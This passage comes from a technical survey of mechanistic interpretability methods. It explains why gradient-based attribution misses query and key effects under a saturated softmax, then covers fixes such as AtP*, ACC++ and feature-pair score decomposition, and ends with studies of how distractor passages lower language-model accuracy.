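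In the same test, UNPACK had a gap of 0.085, almost identical to the 0.084 for information flow routes, which gives queries and keys no credit. Adding the query-key pathway thus helped identify connections between heads but did not clearly improve the ranking of tokens. The test also measures competition poorly, because it leaves the start token in place and every zeroed token keeps its position.

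Methods that hold attention weights fixed can closely match the effects of some interventions. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) used relevance rules instead of gradients to estimate the effect of swapping a component's activation between two sentences of the names task. For the multi-layer perceptrons of GPT-2 Large, their estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects of actual swaps, compared with 0.006 for gradients. Besides the attention weights, their rules for transformers hold LayerNorm's scaling and parts of the activation functions constant, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from freezing attention.

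The effect of removing one token from the full text, even when measured exactly, can be a poor guide to the effect of removing many tokens in sequence. You et al. ranked tokens in the IMDB reviews by their measured single-removal effects, and the gap between the removal curves was 3.14, less than half of what either relevance method achieved. One would expect this if the tokens compete or carry overlapping information.

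## Why gradients miss keys and queries that matter

Attributions with frozen attention give queries and keys no credit. An ordinary gradient passes through the softmax, so it can give them credit. But when one token already holds nearly all the weight, the softmax is almost flat, and the gradient often misses the queries and keys that direct the head's attention.

### Activation patching and its approximation

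Activation patching runs a model on one prompt, replaces a single activation with its value from a second prompt, and measures how much the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for it. Path patching is a more selective version, which researchers used to map GPT-2's names circuit.

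The method tests causes directly, but every activation needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one gradient. If an activation is $n$ on the original prompt and $n'$ on the other, and $L$ measures the output, the estimated effect of the swap is

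$$\hat I(n) = (n' - n)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every activation in the model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, calculates that for each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this is about 30,000 times faster than real patching.

Nanda recommends using the method to find candidates, which the researcher then checks with real patches. A false negative is worse than a false positive, because the researcher never tests the missed component, whereas a false positive adds only one extra run.

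### Two tokens and a flat softmax

Suppose a head reads two source tokens and the first scores 8 higher than the second. The first token's weight is $1/(1+e^{-8})$, or 0.9997, and the slope of that weight with respect to its score is 0.9997 × 0.0003, about 0.0003. If patching the first token's key lowers its score by 10, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.003. The score gap actually goes from 8 to −2, and the weight falls by 0.88, to 0.12.

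| Score gap before | Score gap after | True change in weight | Change predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| 8 | −2 | −0.88 | −0.003 |
| 8 | −8 | −0.999 | −0.005 |
| −2 | 8 | +0.88 | +1.05 |

The gradient works well for a small change in a head that divides its attention. It fails in the second and third rows because the starting point is saturated, with a weight so close to 0 or 1 that small score changes barely move it. The last row reverses the patch in the second row. The gradient is then taken at a steeper point and slightly overestimates the change, so the choice of starting prompt can determine whether a key looks important.

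The losing token gets almost no gradient either. Its weight is 0.0003 and its slope is the same as the winner's, although a patch that raised its score by 10 would give it 0.88 of the weight. The score gradient derived earlier, $a_k(v_k - o)$, is small for the winner because the output $o$ almost equals $v_k$, and small for the loser because $a_k$ is almost zero. This is a serious problem in a search for inhibition, because if an earlier head has completely suppressed a competitor, the gradient is almost zero for the key or query it used to do so.

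*LASER* (2024) tackles the same saturation in training. It applies the attention weights to the exponentials of the values, which keeps the gradients larger.

Linear estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applies the method to connections between components and reports a weak fit to real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$). Along the line of best fit, the true effects are about half as large as the estimates.

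### Recomputing the softmax

AtP\*, the method that Kramár and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after it. Let $g_j = \partial L/\partial a_j$ be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the weight on source token $j$. For a patched query, the method combines the new query with the original keys, computes the new weights $a_j'$, and estimates

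$$\hat I_{\text{query}} = \sum_j (a_j' - a_j)\,g_j$$

Later query positions can all read the same key, so the estimate for the key of token $t$ adds up the changes at every query position $q$:

$$\hat I_{\text{key}}(t) = \sum_q \sum_j \left(a_{qj}^{(t)} - a_{qj}\right) g_{qj}$$

Here $a_{qj}^{(t)}$ is the weight on token $j$ after patching only the key of token $t$. Both formulas sum over the whole row of weights, so they include the weight that other tokens gain or lose. In the two-token example, they use the true fall of 0.88 instead of 0.003.

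Computing the key formula directly would mean recalculating every row for every key, which takes on the order of $T^3$ operations for $T$ tokens. There is a shortcut, because patching one key changes only one score in each row. The other weights keep their ratios, which reduces the inner sum to

$$\frac{a_t' - a_t}{1 - a_t}\Bigl(g_t - \sum_j a_j g_j\Bigr)$$

The only weight that must be recomputed is that of token $t$, so the work drops to the order of $T^2$. If the patch drives that weight to zero, the expression is the earlier exclusion effect with its sign reversed and the values replaced by the gradients $g_j$. Correcting all keys and queries takes less computation than two forward passes of the model.

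### The test on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tested the repair on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One prompt pair tested recall of a city's country, with Barcelona in the first prompt and Beijing in the second. Another pair used the names-task prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" and changed the giver to Ashley in the second prompt. A third pair consisted of two unrelated passages of ordinary text. They also used a larger set of 120 pairs built from six names.

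For the attention layers, they treated each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as a separate component. They patched each component in turn to measure its true effect on the log probability of the correct next token. They then ranked the components by the size of this effect and compared the ranking with the one from the estimates.

In Pythia-12B on the city prompts, plain attribution patching gave low ranks to many components with large true effects, especially keys and queries. Patching many of these false negatives changed an attention weight a lot, which supports saturation as the cause. Recomputing the softmax greatly reduced the false negatives and accounted for most of the improvement here. Kramár and colleagues plot the two rankings but do not count the false negatives removed, so the gain is hard to quantify.

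They also measured how many forward passes it takes to find and confirm the most important components by working down each list. The full AtP\* method still missed some of these components, but only a small minority, as the results for finding 90% of them showed. Results on the unrelated passages were only somewhat worse, so the method doesn't seem to need carefully matched prompts.

The evidence is about how well the estimates rank effects, which is enough for a search whose results are then checked with real patching. It doesn't establish that the estimated effects have the right size. The rankings also looked notably worse on the names task when the researchers ran the second prompt and patched in activations from the original one, which they couldn't satisfactorily explain.

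### Errors from cancellation

Some false negatives arise because a component's effects nearly cancel, rather than because the softmax is flat. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the reduction by 10%, as 0.99, the estimated total effect is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

The second change in AtP\*, called GradDrop, addresses this cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. The cancellation stops in the pass that blocks the layer carrying the opposing effect.

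Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that GradDrop recovered in the city example. For two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused that error, it must have been between indirect paths. Cancellation varies from prompt to prompt, which makes GradDrop less useful for averages over many prompt pairs. For attention components in that setting, Kramár and colleagues recommend the softmax repair without GradDrop.

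Neither change guarantees finding every component that matters. As a check, they patch random subsets of the remaining components together and use the results to put a statistical upper bound on the largest missed effect.

### Later replacements for the single gradient

Integrated gradients average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes EAP-IG, the version for connections between components, which takes these points along a straight line between the prompts' input embeddings. Some of these points can fall where the softmax is steep. In the two-token example, averaging the slopes at score gaps of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 predicts a fall of 0.75, and using ten evenly spaced points predicts 0.82.

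In a real model, the scores may not change evenly when the embeddings do, so sampling only a few points can miss the steep region. Every other component also changes along the path, so the average no longer describes the effect of patching one activation in an otherwise original run. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that path methods reduce saturation but still depend on the starting point and the path. *EAP-GP* (2025) adapts the path to avoid flat regions, but its results got worse with more than five steps. The tracing method ACC++ also uses integrated gradients.

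Relevance patching (RelP), from the previous section, does not help with queries and keys. It holds the attention weights constant, so its estimate for every query and key is exactly zero, while the ordinary gradient at least gives a small number. Its gains over the ordinary gradient were also smaller for attention outputs than for multi-layer perceptrons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M that were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, with much less computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still holds the attention weights constant when it applies RelP.

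*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) identifies another way for the gradient to vanish. Suppose three tokens have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two doesn't change the output, because its weight shifts to the other, and the score gradient is zero. Removing both changes the output from 1 to 0. Recomputing the softmax for one key doesn't help, because actually patching that key has no effect either. Whether the zero gradient is an error depends on whether the researcher wants the effect of one change or of several together.

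Their method, GIM, is designed to capture the joint effect. During the backward pass, it computes the softmax gradient at a temperature of 2, which flattens the weights so that tokens with different values contribute more to the gradient. This only partly corrects saturation. In the two-token example, it raises the predicted fall from 0.003 to at most 0.18. GIM also treats LayerNorm's scaling factor as constant and halves gradients where two activations are multiplied.

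GIM scored 2.13 on average on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well the selected parts of a model reproduce its behaviour. EAP-IG scored 1.56 and the single-gradient version 0.93. The softmax change probably explains little of this lead. Edin and colleagues removed one change at a time in a related test of token attributions. A faithfulness score for Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions fell from 0.69 to 0.68 without the softmax change, to 0.45 without the halving, and to 0.36 without the LayerNorm change. They did not repeat this comparison on the benchmark.

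*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the scores instead of reading them off a gradient. Each training step picks a random number of components to keep, mixes activations from the second prompt into the others, reruns the model and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. The first step gives a form of input times gradient, but later steps use the model's output under many mixtures, with every softmax recomputed. The method averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, and the runner-up averaged 1.95. Arora and colleagues caution that the benchmark's score has no upper limit and mostly rewards large circuits. Training needs many runs over a set of prompt pairs, while AtP\* can work from one pair.

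### What AtP\* still treats as linear

AtP\* recomputes only the softmax that the patched query or key feeds directly. The gradients $g_j$ come from the original run, so AtP\* still approximates everything after the new attention weights linearly, including LayerNorm, the multi-layer perceptrons and the softmax of every later head.

In a chain of heads, the original problem can return in a later head. Suppose a patched query changes what one head copies, and this moves the score gap in a later head from 8 to −2. AtP\* computes the first head's new weights correctly, but it uses a slope of 0.0003 for the second head and misses nearly all of its response. AtP\* also uses the plain gradient through the name movers' softmax when it estimates the effect of patching an S-inhibition head's output, because the patch is to that output and not to the name movers' queries.

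Kramár and colleagues describe an extension that estimates each connection between two components and recomputes the softmax wherever a connection ends in a query or key. It would cover the step from an S-inhibition head to a name mover, but would still treat the layers after the name mover as linear. It also needs more compute as prompts get longer.

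## Explaining why a head chose one token over another

Patching and its approximations can show that a query or key matters, but not which information in it led the head to attend where it did. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 split attention scores into smaller parts to find that information. To explain why a head chose one token over another, they must also account for how each part affects the competing scores. The methods differ most in how they handle this.

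### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream, so if the stream is a sum of features, an attention score is a sum of interactions between pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the source token. Kamath and colleagues used this property to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each layer and multiplied out the dot product:

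$$s_j = \sum_{m,n} f_m(q)\,f_n(j)\;u_m^\top W u_n + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $f_m(q)$ is the activation of feature $m$ at the query position, and $f_n(j)$ is the activation of feature $n$ at source token $j$. The vectors $u$ are the features' directions in the residual stream, and $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The error terms cover what the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. All the terms add up to the score.

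A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine, so Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to a link between a feature at one token and a feature in the next layer at another. This "head loading" is the product of the two features' activations, the head's attention weight, and how strongly the head's output-value circuit turns the first feature into the second. They link only features in adjacent layers, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features.

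In one example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An attribution graph with frozen attention traces the answer to the first "Sally" but doesn't explain why the heads attended to it. The score split shows that the relevant heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads had moved the information about "Aunt" onto the token "Sally".

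Kamath and colleagues then removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores. The values were unchanged, so the heads could still have copied the name. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is direct evidence that the features affect which token the heads attend to, separately from what they copy.

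Several feature matches can contribute to one attention score. When a text mentions an aunt called Mary Sue and ends with "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature at the query position interacts with a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue". Features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions also interact. The "Mary" features interact only weakly with the aunt-and-uncle features, so the two matches add separately to the score for "Sue".

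### Moving the "correct answer" feature

Kamath and colleagues also asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B".

The score split identifies a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. This feature interacts with information at the query position that a multiple-choice answer is due, and with the query bias. Unlike a key bias, a query bias can favour some source tokens over others. Here it makes the heads generally tend to attend to correct answers, and this tendency becomes stronger when the model has to choose an option.

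To test this, the researchers changed the key-side feature in three ways. They reduced it on option B's tokens, reduced it on B while adding it to A, and reduced it on B while adding it to C. They present the resulting changes in the model's answer as validating the mechanism.

The softmax explains why the second and third tests are useful. Suppose A, B and C are the only tokens, and the feature gives B a margin of 3 over the other two. B then has 0.91 of the weight, and A and C have 0.045 each. Removing the feature from B leaves each token with a third of the weight, which shows that B's lead depends on the feature but doesn't make another token win. Removing the feature from B and adding it to A gives A 0.91 of the weight.

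The origin of the "correct answer" feature is less clear. The feature seems to combine a feature for 1945 as the year the war ended with features for "end of World War II" in the question. But much of the input from other tokens runs through error terms, so Kamath and colleagues could not trace that input further.

### Heads that check whether yellow fits banana

Another prompt has Haiku answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", or "No" if the stated colour is red. Two sets of heads directly check whether the stated colour matches the banana. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

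Both sets of heads collect information at the colour word and can attend back to "banana". In the concordance heads, the attention score rises when "yellow" features interact with "banana" features and falls when "red" features do. The discordance heads have the opposite pattern. When a concordance head attends to "banana", it writes a feature for plausible properties, which leads to the answer "Yes". A discordance head writes a feature for discordant statements, which leads to "No".

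In the yellow version of the prompt, Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature in the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also flipped the answer.

These heads effectively test one token's score against a threshold set by the other tokens. If the exponentials of all the other tokens' scores sum to $R$, "banana" gets more than half the weight when its score exceeds $\log R$. With $R = 20$, the threshold is 3.0. A score of 5 for a matching colour gives "banana" a weight of 0.88, and a score of 1 for a mismatch gives it 0.12. If $R$ were 200, the matching colour would give it a weight of only 0.43. The interaction between "yellow" and "banana" therefore explains the score, but whether that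 score is enough for "banana" to get most of the weight depends on the other tokens.

The same heads seem to check arithmetic. Haiku accepts "18+5=23" and rejects "18+6=23". At "23", a feature for numbers separated by 5 raises the concordance heads' scores for "5" and lowers them for "6". Kamath and colleagues again saw no clear sign that the model first computes the sum.

Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a correct statement has to pass several checks, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. That would fit the result, but the same amount of steering may not shift the attention weights equally in different heads, which could also explain the difference.

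### From scores to choices

Attention weights also depend on the competing tokens' scores, so a researcher needs the terms for those tokens too. Kamath and colleagues' method splits every source token's score into terms, including negative ones, but they had no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects and found them by hand.

A researcher can split a comparison of two tokens exactly, because the difference between their scores determines the ratio of their weights. Subtracting one token's list of score terms from the other's cancels any term that is equal for both, however large. The remaining terms explain why one token has more weight than the other, but not how much weight either has.

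*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds the interacting features differently, by searching the joint space of queries and keys for small, interpretable subspaces, such as those for semantic categories or for binding, which links items that belong together in a text. Attention scores are high when the features of a query and a key align in these subspaces. The method attributes scores to the subspaces, so explaining the attention weights takes another step.

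Other heads can also respond when an intervention changes one head's attention. In the "Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues steered roughly 3% to 10% of Haiku's heads. When they froze the attention weights of all the other heads, they got the same effect by steering fewer than half as many. They suspect that a later head normally starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. GPT-2's backup name movers compensate in a similar way.

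Freezing the other heads is useful here because it isolates what the steered heads do. Leaving them free shows how the whole model reacts.

### Comparing a score with the average of its rivals

Attention-causal communication (ACC) accounts for the competing tokens in the quantity it explains. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced it to find low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. The method looks for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace they write to, without which the head would not have attended to that token. It needs one run of the model and no sparse autoencoders or comparison prompts.

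The softmax complicates this search because the effects of different signals on a weight don't add. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster about the method, therefore use a linear measure called relative attention. For $d$ source tokens, it is the score of token $i$ minus the average of all the other scores:

$$r_i = s_i - \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s_j$$

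ACC first splits this amount among channels obtained by decomposing the head's query-key matrix, as in the two researchers' earlier tracing work. It keeps the smallest set of channels that accounts for the total, then does the same for the components that write to them.

Unlike a raw score, relative attention does not change when a constant is added to every score, and it gives positive credit to a signal that lowers a competitor's score. It is also positive whenever a token has more than an equal share of the weight. However, it treats all competitors alike, as the example with scores 3, 2, 0 and 0 shows.

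| Change | Relative attention of A | Weight of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 0.68 |
| B's score rises from 2 to 4 | 1.67 | 0.26 |
| C's score rises from 0 to 2 | 1.67 | 0.56 |

Both changes reduce A's relative attention by the same amount, but A loses far more weight to B, which was already a strong competitor. The problem gets worse in a long text. With 1,001 source tokens, raising one competitor's score by 10 lowers every other token's relative attention by only 0.01, even though that competitor could then take most of the weight.

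ACC also found control signals for attention sinks on the names task. These signals were at the source token in GPT-2 and at the query position in Google's Gemma-2 2B. A model can thus direct weight to a sink either by marking the sink or by preparing the query to match it.

### Removing signals until the weight falls

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) replaces relative attention with the true attention weight. Its method, ACC++, looks for a small set of signals whose removal would push that weight below a threshold. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one channel, on either the query side or the key side. Removing a key-side signal removes it from every source token at once, so the competing tokens' scores can change too.

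ACC++ ranks the signals with integrated gradients. It multiplies all the scores by a number $t$ that rises from 0 to 1, which takes the head from equal weights to its actual weights. If a signal adds $c_j$ to the score of each source token $j$, its credit for the weight on token $i$ is

$$\int_0^1 a_i(t)\Bigl(c_i-\sum_j a_j(t)\,c_j\Bigr)dt$$

The sum compares the signal's effect on the chosen token with its average effect on all the source tokens. This average is weighted by attention at each point along the path, so strong competitors count more than weak ones. The path starts where the softmax is not saturated, which helps avoid near-zero gradients.

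Suppose a head attends only to "Mary" and "John", and both scores start at 0. One signal adds 2 to both scores, and another subtracts 2 from John's. The final scores are 2 for Mary and 0 for John, so Mary's weight is 0.88.

| Signal | Effect on Mary's score | Effect on John's score | Relative attention credit | ACC++ credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises both names | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Inhibits John | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0.38 |

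Splitting Mary's score alone would give all the credit to the first signal, which doesn't affect the choice, and none to the inhibition that determines it. Both versions of ACC correct this. The ACC++ credit of 0.38 is the rise in Mary's weight from an equal share of 0.50.

ACC++ ranks the signals once, then removes them in that order, recomputing the softmax until the weight falls below $k/d$, where $d$ is the number of source tokens. Franco and colleagues use $k = 2.5$ for the names task, so the threshold is 0.125 when there are 20 source tokens. They chose this value from the distribution of attention weights, and a lower value would produce larger graphs. ACC++ doesn't re-rank the signals as removals change the competition among tokens, so it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible set.

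The method builds a circuit by starting with the components that affect the answer directly and repeating the search for each attention head it reaches. On the names task and two others, the graphs from ACC++ had fewer nodes and edges on average than those from ACC. The ACC++ graphs match published reference circuits about as well as the ACC graphs do. Removing or strengthening the signals in the ACC++ graphs changes the models' performance on the task much more than doing the same to random signals.

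Other changes in ACC++ besides the softmax objective could also have contributed to the reduction. ACC++ ranks signals differently, and for models with rotary position embeddings, including Gemma, it uses one matrix per head instead of a separate matrix for each distance between tokens. Franco and colleagues compare the complete methods, so the results don't separate the effects of these changes.

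The stopping rule alone could make a large difference. Suppose a token has half the weight among 20 source tokens and its 19 competitors have equal scores. Its relative attention is then $\log 19$, or 2.94, and ACC has to explain all of it. ACC++ can stop once it has explained enough to bring the token's weight down to the threshold of 0.125, which takes a score drop of only $\log 7$, or 1.95, about two thirds of the lead. The difference compounds because each signal that ACC++ keeps can lead to another search further back.

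Neither version gives a full account of tokens that lose the competition. ACC++ starts with a high-weight token, so it can identify inhibition of that token's rivals, but it doesn't start with a relevant token the head failed to attend to and trace the signals that suppressed it. Franco and Crovella's 2024 tracing work followed only positive score terms, though they observed that strongly negative terms help determine when a head does not attend to a token. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused a multi-layer perceptron to write one of the signals it finds.

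### Different prompts, different circuits

ACC++ traces each prompt separately, so it can show whether a model uses the same circuit throughout a task. Franco and colleagues tested this on the names task with 3,000 prompts, made up of 15 wordings, two name orders and 100 examples of each combination. They traced the prompts that GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B answered correctly, then grouped the circuits by how many of their connections and channels they shared.

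GPT-2's circuits group cleanly by the order of the names, with little sign of further grouping by wording. Pythia's circuits group mainly by wording, and Gemma's group only weakly by either. The groups are less distinct when the comparison uses only the heads or their connections, which means much of the variation is in the signals that pass between components.

For example, name mover 9.9 appears in GPT-2's circuits for both name orders but responds to different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct next word is "Kelly", the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that a language model labels "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and name mover 9.9 attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the features at the two positions match.

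Franco and colleagues describe head 8.6 as suppressing "Jack". If that description is right, the head does this at least partly by raising the score of "Kelly", which increases the softmax denominator and so lowers the attention weight on "Jack". This agrees with the earlier sparse-autoencoder analysis of the path from head 8.6 to name mover 9.9.

When the correct name comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the head cannot select it by attending to the second item. The signals for these prompts have more general labels, such as tokens in parallel structures that repeat or mirror an earlier element. The query-side signals to head 9.9 point in partly opposite directions in the representative circuits for the two name orders, so averaging over both orders would partly cancel them.

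A small change in wording can add a step to a circuit. In Pythia, "commuting to the station" introduces a second "to", which the model has to distinguish from the one at the end of the prompt. Head 4.5 appears in an extra place in that circuit, apparently to mark the final "to" as the word before a noun phrase. The circuit for "working at the store", which doesn't introduce a second "to", lacks this step.

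These results weaken the comparison with reference circuits, because one published circuit cannot be the right standard for every prompt if the mechanism varies. They are stronger evidence that the signals differ than evidence of what the signals mean. Franco and colleagues used language models to label the signals, and they describe the labels as suggestive, not conclusive.

### Rules for when a token suppresses an output

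Tracing explains a head's attention on one prompt at a time. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that hold across texts. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small and asked which combinations of input features activate each output feature.

The simplest rule is a skip-gram, a pattern of two items with any text between them. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" could promote "English". An absence rule makes an exception, such as suppressing "English" when "Montreal" appears before "speaks". In one real example from the first layer, an output feature activates when the current token is "then" and "If" appeared earlier.

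About 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of the features well, although the fit is generally worse in later layers. The rules check only whether a promoting pair is present, not how other tokens affect its weight. Their success doesn't show that competition is unimportant. Friedman and colleagues tested them on the texts that activated each feature most strongly and on random texts where the feature was inactive, so few of the inactive examples may have contained both a promoting pair and a strong competitor.

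The search for absence rules starts with the input feature that promotes an output most strongly and the query feature that attends to it most. The next step is to look for another input feature that has a higher attention score with the same query but a negative effect on the output. The paper's abstract reports such rules for more than a quarter of first-layer features, while its introduction reports at least one distractor for more than a third of skip-gram features.

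The suppressing token can lower a head's output both by taking weight from another token and by contributing a negative value of its own. Suppose a head at "speaks" attends to "Vancouver", which has a score of 3 and a value of 1 for "English", and to other tokens that add 20 to the softmax denominator and have a value of zero. The head's output is 0.50. If "Montreal" is also present, with a score of 4 and a value of −1, the output falls to −0.36. Of this drop, 0.29 comes from the weight that "Vancouver" loses and 0.58 from the negative value of "Montreal". An attribution with frozen attention would credit "Montreal" with only the second part.

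Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules, in which the output depends on how often words occur. This follows from the softmax, because each copy of a word adds another exponential to the denominator. If a promoting word and a suppressing word have equal scores and opposite values, the output favours whichever occurs more often.

The search for absence rules can both overcount and undercount suppression by competition. It relies on the model's weights, so it can find suppressing pairs that rarely occur in real text. But it requires the competing feature to have a negative effect of its own, so it misses a token with a value of zero that suppresses an output only by taking attention from the token that promotes it.

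## Adding distractors at fixed context length

A longer text usually contains more source tokens and more distractors, which are passages that resemble the evidence. Either could make a model miss the answer. To separate the two effects, researchers can keep the text's length constant and replace unrelated passages with distractors.

### One irrelevant sentence

Early studies added distractors to short problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about somebody's shoe size, to each of 100 school maths problems. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Some of this fall may come from selection, because the researchers kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved.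 Other changes in wording might therefore have lowered accuracy too.

Their comparison of on-topic and off-topic sentences avoids that difficulty. Accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was not. A single sentence adds few tokens, so the difference must come from its content. The cause may not be competition for attention, though, because a common error was to use the irrelevant number in the calculation, which a model could do even if it had attended to every relevant fact. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later controlled the distractors more precisely and found that they affected both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic.

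Unrelated text can do more harm than related text. Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, asked true-or-false questions that required two facts, and padded the facts with irrelevant text up to a total of 3,000 tokens. For most models, passages from books did more harm than paragraphs from the same task, the opposite of what they expected. This may be because they had excluded paragraphs that mentioned the people or things in the key facts. A head that matches a particular name can give a low score to a similar paragraph about somebody else, so similarity of topic does not reliably predict the margin.

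### The first tenth of the distractors

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, varied the share of distracting text in contexts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They used four question-answering datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps. Each context held one passage with the answer, shuffled among three kinds of other passages of about 100 to 150 tokens:

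- filler, which repeats "The grass is green. The sky is blue" and similar sentences;
- random passages from Wikipedia;
- related passages, which a keyword search found for the question and from which a language model removed any that contained the answer.

A share $p$ of the distractors was related, and the rest was either all filler or all random. The researchers tested two Llama and two Qwen models on 200 questions per setting, and another model judged the answers. The table gives some of the accuracies at 128,000 tokens when the rest was filler.

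| Model and dataset | No related passages | 10% related | All related | Share of the loss in the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 87.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 68.0 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 81.0 | 41.0 | 32.0 | 82% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Natural Questions | 91.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 | 50% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, PopQA | 98.0 | 94.0 | 80.0 | 22% |

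If every related passage lowered accuracy equally, the last column would be 10% in every row. (The paper's text gives 58% for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, but its accuracies give 63%, and 58% is the figure for Llama-3.1-8B.) With 200 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of up to about 3.5 points, so the shares are rough. In most combinations, the early drop is still much larger than a linear decline would give, though the largest model's decline is closer to linear on PopQA. The effect is also weaker in short contexts. At 4,000 tokens, the first 10% of related passages did not lower Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, and replacing all the filler lowered it by only 6.5 points.

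### Why the attention curve is convex

Gao and colleagues explain the early drop with the softmax denominator. Suppose the evidence has $T_g$ tokens and the distractors $T_d$, and that all tokens of one kind have the same score. The evidence has a margin $\Delta_e$ over filler and a smaller margin $\Delta_h$ over related passages. Dividing every exponential by that of an evidence token gives the total weight on the evidence:

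$$\alpha(p) = \frac{T_g}{T_g + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}, \qquad a = T_d e^{-\Delta_e}, \quad b = T_d e^{-\Delta_h}$$

Here $c$ covers the question and the instructions. The published lemma has 1 in place of $T_g$:

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}$$

Gao and colleagues make this simplification because the evidence is short compared with the distractors. It effectively shrinks the evidence to a single token.

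In both versions the denominator $D(p)$ is a straight line in $p$ with slope $b-a$, so the weight is a constant divided by a straight line. For the published version, the derivatives are

$$\alpha'(p) = -\frac{b-a}{D(p)^2}, \qquad \alpha''(p) = \frac{2(b-a)^2}{D(p)^3}$$

Related passages have the smaller margin, so $b > a$. The first derivative is then negative and the second positive, so the weight falls steeply at first and then levels off. Each related passage adds the same amount to the denominator, but as the denominator grows, that amount becomes a smaller fraction of it.

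For an example, take 128,000 distractor tokens, an evidence passage of 125 tokens, margins of 8.5 and 2.5, and $c = 0$.

| Share of related passages | Weight, published formula | Weight, with the evidence's length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.037 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 0.0076 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.0009 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.0002 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.0001 | 0.012 |

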